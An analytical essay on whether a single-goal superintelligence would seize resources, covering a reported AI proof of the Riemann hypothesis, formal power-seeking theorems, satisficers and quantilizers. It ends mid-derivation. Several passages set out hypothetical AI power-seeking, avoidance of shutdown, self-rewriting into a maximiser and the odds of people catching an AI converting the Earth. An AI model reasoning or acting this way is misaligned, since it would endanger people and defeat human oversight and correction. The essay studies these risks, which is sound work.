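In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue for a stricter standard, under which a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody has read are not yet a proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AIs. Its second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to rebuild the ideas for themselves.

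A superintelligence whose only goal was a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense would need some people to stay alive, because otherwise nobody could understand the proof. Yudkowsky thought a careless designer would leave out a similar requirement, that there must be somebody to report the answer to. But this would offer little protection, because a handful of number theorists would be enough to meet the goal, and the AI would have no reason to keep them alive once they had followed the argument.

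### Was it a test of the story?

Williams connects the proof directly with Bostrom's scenario, as did many others that week. Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named long in advance. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so nobody could make a bomb from it straight away, but the same production line might reach that level. In the fuller version that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky worries that the methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making better AI.

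These reactions are about AI's capabilities, whereas the catastrophe comes from an AI's goals. The hypothesis has played two parts in discussions of AI risk. In Minsky's, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's story, it is an innocent goal that leads to disaster. In the canary argument, it is a problem so hard that any AI able to solve it must be dangerously capable. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland used it in this second way in 2024 when he said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

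The proof came much sooner than forecasters had expected. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that somebody would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Some people replied that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, granted this, but said that finding far more efficient ways to build AI might then also turn out to be easier than expected. Häggström expects AI systems to become capable enough at AI research within months to begin runaway self-improvement. Williams leaves open the less alarming possibility that the skill needed for such a proof doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

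Josh Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, comes closer to the original story because he looks at how Claude behaved. He agrees that powerful AI is coming soon, but thinks it lucky that superhuman research has arrived before AIs with broad aims of their own in the real world. As far as anyone knows, Claude worked on the proof, when it could instead have told Alpöge that the problem was beyond it or tried to break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for somebody else's solution. Snider takes this as a reason to hope that such AIs could do much of the research needed to make later ones safe.

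Some of this evidence is thin. Snider infers that nothing went wrong largely because he saw no news of a problem. One commenter on his post asked how weeks of research differ from acting independently in the real world. Another suspected that the methods that keep Claude well behaved would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to get around them.

In one version of the catastrophe, the AI needs matter to find a proof. The main factual assumption behind that version turned out to be wrong for this problem, because existing computers were enough. An AI with Claude's skill would have gained almost nothing by converting the Earth. But an agent has to decide before it knows how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz reports that Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that an effort like this would succeed within 40 days. A powerful agent that wanted only a proof, and was that pessimistic,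 could have concluded that it needed far more hardware. A sensible one would still have tried existing computers first, if it could accept the delay.

The proof doesn't affect the version in which the AI wants more certainty. If anything, that version is easier to picture, because we can now say exactly what doubt is left. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had undiscovered bugs. Most mathematicians won't worry about that, but an agent that cared only about certainty could write more checkers and run them on more machines.

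The endless search can no longer happen with the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof exists, so that version of the story needs another problem. An obvious candidate is P versus NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Aaronson now puts it at the top of the list of open questions. The argument is the same whichever problem one picks, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect it.

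One part of Mowshowitz's post is headed "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", and there are good reasons to agree. The catastrophe requires an agent that has a proof as its only goal and is able to dismantle planets. Claude can't dismantle planets, and it wasn't pursuing the proof for its own sake in anything like the way the story requires. It was helping a person who had asked for one, which is the arrangement that Yudkowsky thought would go wrong only by mistake. November 2026 would have looked the same whether or not superintelligences with a single goal would convert the solar system, so our survival is almost no evidence either way.

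The event is evidence against a belief that many people seem to have taken from the story, that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have to be the sort of agent that takes planets to do it. Claude proved it and seems to have used nothing more than some of Anthropic's computers. This doesn't show what a far more capable agent would have done in Claude's place in August if its only goal had been a proof and its first attempt had just failed.

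## What do the mathematical models of resource-seeking prove?

Several researchers have tried to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument into mathematics. They prove theorems about what a simplified agent would do in a simplified world. How far these results apply to a superintelligence depends on what the models leave out.

### A universe divided into regions

The model closest to the question of computronium is in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). It divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and splits its resources among the regions. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, such as energy, matter or a technology. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region separately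 and follows the plan with the highest total score.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it borrows and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later return more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

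1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of its best plans leaves idle. Then at least one best plan takes resources from that region.
2. Suppose also that the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan takes resources from that region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the difference between the region's best and worst states, by the agent's own scoring.

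The proof of the second theorem starts with any plan that gets nothing from the region and replaces it with one that extracts a net gain of resources there and spends it elsewhere. The region's score stays the same because the agent is indifferent to what happens there, and the score elsewhere goes up, so the original plan wasn't the best. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" acknowledges that the theorems aren't difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument convincing.

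The theorems also prove only that the agent takes *something* from the region. An agent that put a few solar panels in a desert would satisfy them. Whether an agent takes everything depends on how much it can use.

### An example with twenty bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resource-seeking in a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Its goal is to end with as many 1s as possible, though a 1 may count for more in some regions than in others.

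Suppose there are two regions, A and H, of ten bits each. Region A starts with ten 0s, and each 1 there adds 1 to the agent's utility. People live in region H, which starts with five 1s and five 0s, arranged exactly as they like. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent stays out of H, the best it can do is burn five of the bits in A and use the energy to flip the other five, for a score of 5. If it is indifferent to H, it can score 10 by burning all ten bits there and flipping all ten in A, so it destroys H completely. The table shows the best plan when the agent does care about H.

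| Value of a 1 in H | Region A at the end | Region H at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten 1s | Ten burned bits |
| 0.2 | Ten 1s | Ten burned bits |
| 0.8 | Eight 1s, two burned bits | Four 1s, six burned bits |
| 2 | Two 1s, the rest burned or useless | Ten 1s |

The third theorem covers the second row. H's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the agent gains 5 in region A, so it will certainly take something. In the last row the agent cares more about H than about its own region, so it sacrifices A to fill H with 1s, which erases the five 0s that the people liked. The agent never leaves H as it found it, whatever value it puts on the 1s there. The authors think the same would happen to us, because human preferences are complicated and a maximiser pushes each region to an extreme.

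The result changes if the agent has less to do. If A had started with seven 1s and three 0s, an agent indifferent to H would need to burn only three of H's bits. It would have no use for the other seven, but it would lose nothing by burning them, so the people in H couldn't count on keeping them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because space has much more energy, since it could collect both. Each square metre of land gets roughly 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter. An objector would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. By the same reasoning, the agent in the model trades with people only for as long as it gets more that way than by force. This is a good reply to the argument from abundance, but it depends on the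 agent still having a use for the extra energy.

The model does not explain why an agent would want computronium, even though *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online guide, introduces the result with an agent that would probably want a lot of it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The agent in the model always finds the best plan, however complicated, so it has no use for more thinking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and suggest that a model of an agent with limited abilities might reveal a reason to acquire computing power. Their own model could only approximate such a reason with a rule, which they call ad hoc, that the agent can act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources. The model also doesn't properly account for rivals, because other agents can exist in a region only if the main agent can already predict how they will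 respond.

### What would be best for most goals?

The Bit Universe has one particular utility function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what behaviour would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and some actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. The discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count, so at γ = 0.9 a reward one step later is worth nine-tenths as much. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward the agent collects on average.

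They define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting from s with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't change it. It then averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total to roughly a reward per step.

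Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can choose between two places and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, because the larger of the two rewards averages 2/3. For a very patient agent with n places to choose from, power is n/(n + 1). More options never reduce power in this example, but they soon add little. Power is 0.9 with nine places and 0.99 with 99, and a hundredth place adds only about 0.0001.

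Here, an option wins for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour that option as favour the alternative. For example, suppose a robot can either be switched off for good or settle in one of three rooms, and each of these four final states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to distribute the four rewards among the states. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so a patient robot does best by staying on in three-quarters of the cases.

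The theorems apply only to environments with a certain symmetry. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For the robot, swapping "off" with the first room turns any reward function that makes "off" best into one that makes the first room best, so "off" can't be best under more reward functions than the first room is. The main theorem applies this idea to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting states, provided the sets are suitably separate from the remaining possibilities.

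Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the player dies, the game stays on the "game over" screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though very few resemble the game's real scoring system. By the same reasoning, an agent that maximises long-run reward would usually avoid being switched off.

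These results don't show that agents would convert planets into computers. The paper only conjectures that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It also proves that seeking power isn't always worthwhile. In one small environment, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3. The first state gives access to everything the second does and more, but when rewards are random, moving to the second is best with probability 2/3, because going to the first would be a detour for most goals.

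An appendix to the paper comes closer to the value of computing, because it also measures power by the best policy an agent knows about. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket it is. In the appendix's example, rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has power 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach three of the five final states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five, even though the world hasn't changed. If more computing leads to better plans, this is a reason to want it, although the benefit ends once the agent has found the best policy.

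Real AI systems rarely have optimal policies, but Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to "retargetable" decision-making procedures. These can be directed towards a different outcome by changing their settings, as a satnav can by entering a new destination. He also proves that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the settings leads to power-seeking. His prediction that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world goes well beyond these theorems.

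### When is it always better to have more options?

Tarsney uses a more general model, without regions or rewards at each step. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and its utility function assigns a value to each outcome. At any point it has a set of lotteries available, each a list of outcomes with their probabilities. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than any other to be the favourite, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

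The main idea is a simple inequality. If L is the set of lotteries an agent has now, and L′ contains all of L and perhaps some others, then

highest expected utility in L′ ≥ highest expected utility in L

The best lottery in L is still available in L′, so the agent can always choose it again. Ana's train scored 9 and her car 8.2. When someone tells her about a bus, she takes it if it scores 9.5 and ignores it if it scores 6, so she never ends up below 9.

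Tarsney's first proposition follows from this. If one choice leads to a strictly larger set of lotteries, a random agent is more likely than not to make it. His second proposition is about sets that are larger "in every direction", meaning that whichever lottery the agent had before, it can now shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that cares about anything strictly prefers such a set. It would even give something up or take some risk to get it, though the proposition doesn't determine how much. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might enlarge an agent's options in this way, because they improve its chances whatever it is trying to do. He admits that this is quite an idealisation.

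The approach also applies to information. If an agent can learn something without giving anything up, it can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so the information never makes its prospects worse. Computing can help an agent get more out of the evidence it already has, so this gives some support to the idea that nearly every agent has a use for computing.

Two further propositions cover cases where the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set, as in the robot example, rather than the smaller set itself. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, and strictly more likely if the copy lies inside the larger set without touching its boundary.

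But many pairs of situations can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out one outcome, and the result is then chosen at random from the other nine. The second gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes is certain to get one it likes with the first button, but has only an 11/12 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one of the ten has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first button and a 1/4 chance with the second. The two agents therefore prefer different buttons. Tarsney proves that no power ranking covering every situation could predict what random agents would tend to choose.

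He thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. We can learn much less from the propositions if an AI is in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and rules out other things it wants.

The inequality holds only if getting the new options leaves all the old ones in place. The earlier example, in which an AI that wants only to cure a disease could raise its chance of success from 95% to 96% by converting the Earth, assumed that the conversion was instantaneous and that nobody interfered. If a cure is worth 100 now and loses half a point for each year of delay, a conversion that takes three years gives an expected value of 0.96 × 98.5 = 94.56, less than the 95 the AI would get by starting on the cure now.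 After the conversion, the AI no longer has the option of an immediate cure, so the larger set of lotteries doesn't contain the smaller one.

A hostile response can have the same effect. Suppose the conversion takes no time, but there is a probability p that people notice and destroy the AI before it can find a cure. Its expected utility is then (1 − p) × 96. This is below 95 whenever p is more than about 1%, so even a slight risk makes conversion a bad choice when the benefit is this small. An AI that could raise its chance of success from 5% to 96% would accept far greater risks.

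The time spent gathering resources can matter even when nobody resists. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. He adds that more options take longer to consider, and that having more options than others may cause resentment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid these difficulties by defining the cheap lunch so that it returns whatever it borrows, and by scoring only the final state of the universe.

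### Random desires and missing actions

Like Thorstad, Gallow disputes that an agent will probably go after resources just because they would be useful, but he stresses the drawbacks of getting them. He isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people reply that acquiring things would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

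His agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to like one possible world more than another, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. He then proves that for any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options are to dismantle a planet or leave it alone, she is equally likely to choose either. With three or more options the odds can be unequal, but every option has some chance. With four, each has at least a 12.5% chance of being her choice.

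Gallow does find three biases in what Sia chooses:

- **Less left to chance.** If an action leads to one world for certain, Sia may love or hate the result. If it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, her likes and dislikes partly cancel out, and the spread of its possible expected utilities is only half as wide. The certain action is therefore more likely to come top, and also more likely to come bottom.
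- **Keeping her desires.** If Sia keeps her present desires, she can later choose whichever result she likes best now. If she changes them, her new desires may choose something else.
- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of 26 days, and the game ends when she takes one. If we know nothing about her tastes, the chance that the first prize is her favourite is 1 in 26, so she will probably wait.

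He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology, becoming more intelligent or even staying alive. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since Sia can't be sure what she will choose afterwards. The bias towards having more choices can even endanger her. She may well play Russian roulette if each round she survives gives her another choice and the safe option ends the game.

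Some readers have replied that this leaves out the actions that make resources valuable. In a one-off decision, Sia takes the planet but never gets to use it. They argue that over a series of decisions, most agents with random goals would benefit from more control over the future, so most would take power early and use it later. This argument appeals to the third bias. Suppose that with extra computers Sia could bring about any of 1,000 results for certain, and without them any of 10 others. Her favourite would then be among the 1,000 about 99% of the time. Gallow isn't confident about what agents with random desires would tend to choose in realistic cases, because two of the biases he identifies can conflict. Plans that involve seizing power may outnumber those that don't, but they may also leave more to chance.

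Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what goals are like. In Gallow's model, a world includes the action that led to it, so a cure found with a thousand computers and a cure found with a million are different worlds. Sia's feelings about them are independent, so she might love one and hate the other. The larger set of options she gets by taking the computers can never contain the smaller set she gets by leaving them alone, because each world includes that choice. In Tarsney's model, the agent has preferences about outcomes and can reach the same outcome by different routes.

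Tarsney's model better fits an AI that wants a cure and doesn't care how it gets one. Few of the goals people would deliberately give an AI resemble Sia's. But Gallow has a good objection to deriving resource-seeking from complete ignorance about an agent's goals. We also need to know what the resources would let the agent do, and whether it cares how it gets its results.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

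People who make the informal argument treat it as obvious that more computing "promotes" many goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines two kinds. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. On a fit-based account, promotion depends on how well the action or its results fit the goal.

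The probabilistic account seems natural for a proof or a cure, but we have to specify which alternative we are comparing an action with. If converting the Earth would raise the chance of a cure from 95% to 96%, it promotes the cure compared with doing nothing new. But if building one more laboratory would raise the chance to 97%, conversion makes a cure less likely than the best alternative would. We can say that computing promotes almost every goal compared with doing nothing new, but an expected-utility maximiser compares computing with everything else it could do, so we can't infer from this what the agent will choose. For a goal that comes in degrees, such as making paperclips, we need to know how much better the result would be as well as how likely it is.

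### From the theorems to a catastrophe

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems of this kind don't establish that an AI would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Some of the theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, and others are about trade-offs between regions. He grants that an agent with no concern for people won't treat them well, but finds this unsurprising.

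Thorstad also thinks the models make their agents both too clever and too simple. The agents can overcome all human opposition, yet they choose their actions by adding up a few numbers, with no grasp of the moral reasons against those actions. An agent could instead have limits on what it will do for a gain, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. The models also assume very little about the designers. In the Bit Universe, somebody has to choose how much the agent values the human region, and Thorstad sees no reason why they wouldn't choose a high value.

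The example with twenty bits suggests that giving the human region, H, a high value isn't enough to protect what people want there. When a 1 in H was worth 2, resources flowed into the region, but the agent still overwrote the 0s that people wanted to keep. The designers would have the harder task of getting the agent to value the right states of the region. Thorstad suggests some simple remedies, such as having the agent estimate the probability that people would consider an action morally acceptable rather than catastrophic, and ignore actions that fall below a threshold. This could help a great deal if the estimates are good, but an agent that searches through very many plans might find one whose acceptability it badly misjudges.

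The people who proved the theorems accept much of this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that we could avoid the danger by not building powerful maximisers, or by giving them the right goals for the places where people live. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney argues that we don't need certainty to be worried, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be bad enough. That is a fair point about risk, but the theorems don't give that probability for real AI systems.

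### Which premises do the results support?

The table compares the results with the five premises of the strong claim: that more computing still helps, that the agent can carry out the conversion, that the gain outweighs the drawbacks, that the agent's goals don't prevent it, and that nobody else stops it.

| Result | Support it gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Premise 3, when the resources cost little and the agent has a better use for them elsewhere | Whether computing is one of those uses, and whether the agent cares too little about people |
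| Turner and colleagues | A general form of premise 1, since more options and better plans help with many goals | Whether agents would gather resources, which remains a conjecture |
| Tarsney | Premise 1, if computing helps with every goal, and a little support for premise 3 | How much an agent would pay for more computing |
| Gallow | Limited support for premise 1, when computing leads to more choices later | Whether that bias outweighs the one against leaving things to chance |

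None of the models supports premise 2 or premise 5. They give the agent its abilities from the start, and none includes a rival that makes its own plans. The models in which the agent strips a region assume premise 4, and Thorstad mostly objects to that assumption. Whether premise 1 still holds for a planet's worth of computing depends on whether the agent can ever get close enough to achieving its goal.

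## Would an agent with a limited goal stop?

Some goals are satiable, meaning that an agent can meet them fully, or nearly so, with limited resources. A million paperclips take about a tonne of wire, and a proof takes even less matter. Much of what people ask of AI is like this, so one natural objection to the strong claim is that an agent would have no use for a planet once it had met its goal.

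Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, puts the objection in economic terms. In his model, stronger agents take resources from weaker ones, and the AI is stronger than any human. The AI takes everything if even the last unit of resources would help it. If it is best off with less than the total, it leaves the rest to people, who may still have less than before. Whether an agent that wants only a million paperclips would take everything therefore depends on whether the last unit would help it.

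### The doubt that never quite goes away

Bostrom argues that the agent would not stop because, like the Riemann AI that keeps checking its proof, it can never be certain that it has succeeded. He has in mind a Bayesian agent, which gives each possibility a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Cameras fail, memories get corrupted and counts go wrong, so no amount of ordinary evidence reduces the probability of a mistake to zero.

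Gans summarises two versions of the argument that an agent with a limited goal would always have some use for more matter. In the first, an AI told to make at least a million paperclips makes extra in case it has miscounted. In the second, an AI told to make *exactly* a million can't make extra, so it builds computronium to get better and better at checking whether it has met its goal.

Suppose the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It has finished the job, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that something went wrong. Each round of checking for errors and fixing them makes that chance ten times smaller.

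| Round | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected utility the round adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−10 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 2 | 10^−11 | 9 × 10^−11 |
| 3 | 10^−12 | 9 × 10^−12 |
| 4 | 10^−13 | 9 × 10^−13 |

Round n adds 9 × 10^−(9+n), which is never zero. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it always does another round, even if that round requires taking a planet apart.

Suppose each round of checking loses the agent 10^−12 of utility. The third round gains nine times what it loses, but the fourth would gain only nine-tenths of what it loses, so the agent stops after three. If each round lost a millionth as much, the agent would do only six more. However many rounds it does, their total gain can't exceed 10^−9, because the agent's initial doubt was only 10^−9. The agent therefore won't convert the Earth to check its paperclips if doing so would lose it more than a billionth of what success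 is worth.

The example also favors Bostrom by assuming that every round works equally well. Recounting helps with miscounts but does nothing about a fault that affects every count the same way, such as a wrong idea of what a paperclip is. Bostrom could reply that a bigger computer might let the agent devise a new kind of test, and that even a tiny chance of this is a reason to build one. That's true only if building it has no downside for the agent.

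### When is effort free?

Extra effort doesn't lower an agent's expected utility if its utility function gives no value to anything the effort uses up or puts at risk. For example, an AI that wants only a proof doesn't care about the electricity bill, even if the company that pays the bill cares a great deal.

This makes endless checking a problem for agents with small goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible does better by turning its metal into more paperclips than by using it to recount the ones it has. An AI with other jobs waiting also has better uses for its resources. If it cares about serving all of its millions of users, every processor it uses to recheck yesterday's proof is one it can't use for today's questions. An agent gives up nothing by checking again when it has one limited goal, has apparently met it, and has nothing else to do.

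Even then, taking the planet apart might damage the million paperclips sitting in a warehouse. If the agent has only a billionth of doubt left, a minute risk of damaging them is enough to rule out the plan. But this depends on what the agent wants. If it wants the paperclips to exist forever, people are a threat to them too, and the agent has to compare the danger of acting with the danger of leaving people alone.

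Developers have some reason to build an AI that doesn't mind effort. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill note that people tend to work less hard for an extra dollar once they are rich, because they mind the effort. They think we can probably avoid giving AIs this trait, and suggest training them to work equally hard whether they have $10 or $1,000. That would make the AIs more useful, but it would also remove one ordinary reason to stop when a job is done well enough, so developers would have to supply another.

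### Four kinds of limit

People use "limited goal" to mean several different things, and they don't all give the same protection.

| Limit | Example | Why the agent might still want a planet |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | A million paperclips are worth 1, and nothing is worth more | It can become surer of getting the 1 |
| Deadline | Only paperclips that exist by midnight on Friday count | It might be fast enough to use a lot by Friday |
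| Falling marginal value | Each extra tonne of steel is worth half as much as the one before | More is still slightly better, if getting it is free and safe |
| Satisficing | Any plan with a 99% chance of success will do | A plan that uses the planet will also do |

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can be worth, which keeps an agent from betting everything on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The limit doesn't make the agent stop, and some bounded functions never reach it. If x paperclips are worth x/(x + 1), then 99 are worth 0.99 and 999 are worth 0.999, so the agent always wants another one, even if it is sure how many it has.

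Deadlines work better against slow projects. No known technology could dismantle a planet by Friday, so an AI that cares only about what happens by Friday gains nothing from starting. As *Superintelligence 12* notes, short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable, and so do goals that take few resources to fulfil. But many of the jobs people most want done, such as curing a disease, have no natural deadline, because a cure that comes a day later is still worth having. A deadline also doesn't determine what the agent does after it passes.

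When each extra unit of resources is worth less to an agent than the last, the agent is less willing to take *risks* to get more. Some recent proposals for AI are based on this effect. Satisficing differs because it changes how the agent chooses, and it has caused the most argument.

### May a satisficer take everything?

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe how people often settle for an option that is good enough and move on. A satisficing AI would do the same. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is an expected utility of 9, it reaches the target once it is 90% sure it has made ten, and then has no reason to keep counting.

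A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, has no reason to prefer a modest one. For example, an AI might accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a proof. It could use its present data centre for six months, with a 99.2% chance, or convert the Earth into computers, with a 99.9999% chance. A maximiser that gives no weight to effort has to prefer converting the Earth. The satisficer may pick either plan, because both meet its threshold and its goal doesn't rank them.

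What a satisficer does then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the word "satisficer" doesn't specify. If the AI looks at small, simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably stay in the data centre. If it draws at random from every plan that passes, we'd have to know how many of those plans are drastic to predict what it would do. One reader who discussed the problem online thought that a good enough rule for making this choice might make a satisficer safe. Another suspected that writing such a rule would be as hard as writing a safe utility function.

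Stuart Armstrong thought the problem was worse than this. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he compares the expected utility of having a maximiser in the world with that of having an otherwise identical satisficer. Where U is the utility function they share,

expected U with a maximiser of U ≥ expected U with a satisficer of U

This holds because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong sets aside cases where others punish an agent just for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser is one way to reach its target, and it may be the easiest way when the job is complicated and the rewriting is easy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless someone has very carefully ruled out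 this kind of rewriting.

A reader gave him the example of Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected utility of 9. She goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Becoming a maximiser is the only way she can reach her target.

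If Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she wouldn't need to change herself, because she could decide before the toss to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted this, but took it to mean that such a satisficer would often act like a maximiser already.

His conclusion still seems too strong. If Sally's target had been 8, she'd have had no reason to rewrite anything. The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser never does worse, but a satisficer doesn't care about doing better once it has a plan that meets its target. An AI that needs nine paperclips and has a box of wire can bend the wire, which is simpler than redesigning its own mind. The argument is more worrying when the target is hard to reach by ordinary means. Before November 2026, a 99% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis might have seemed like such a target to an AI.

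People also disagreed about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's version applies the cut-off of nine paperclips *after* averaging, so it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the average is 10. This is a terrible plan for anyone who wants nine paperclips. A reader suggested applying the cut-off *before* averaging, so that no outcome counts for more than 9. The agent then rejects the gamble, but it has become a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it will keep recounting its nine paperclips forever if extra effort doesn't reduce its utility.

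Even a satisficer that never changes itself might build something dangerous. Another reader pointed out that an easy way to get enough of something is often to build a machine that gathers as much of it as possible, and the machine may carry on after the satisficer has enough. Gans argues that an AI might hesitate to switch on a more powerful AI because the new one may keep everything for itself, which is the same control problem we face. He proves that, on his assumptions, a paperclip-making AI never switches on an AI designed to accumulate power.

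The argument depends mostly on two of those assumptions. One is that an AI can improve itself only by making other, specialised AIs. The other is that an AI made to gather power has no other goal. A satisficer that could reliably give its own goal to the new machine would have no reason to expect a conflict with it, but might still not specify carefully when the machine should stop.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

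In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which has a more definite rule for choosing among good plans. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her paper came out the following year.

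A quantilizer needs a list of possible actions, a score for each one, and a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It also needs a number q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions from best to worst by score.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the ranking until their probabilities in the base distribution add up to q. (If the last one would take the total past q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.)
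3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer acts as a careful person would on the 1% of days when their actions score highest. With q = 1, it just imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might conceivably take.

The point of the design is a limit on how much harm it can do. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

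Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose each action also has a cost that the score leaves out, and this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all the actions gives

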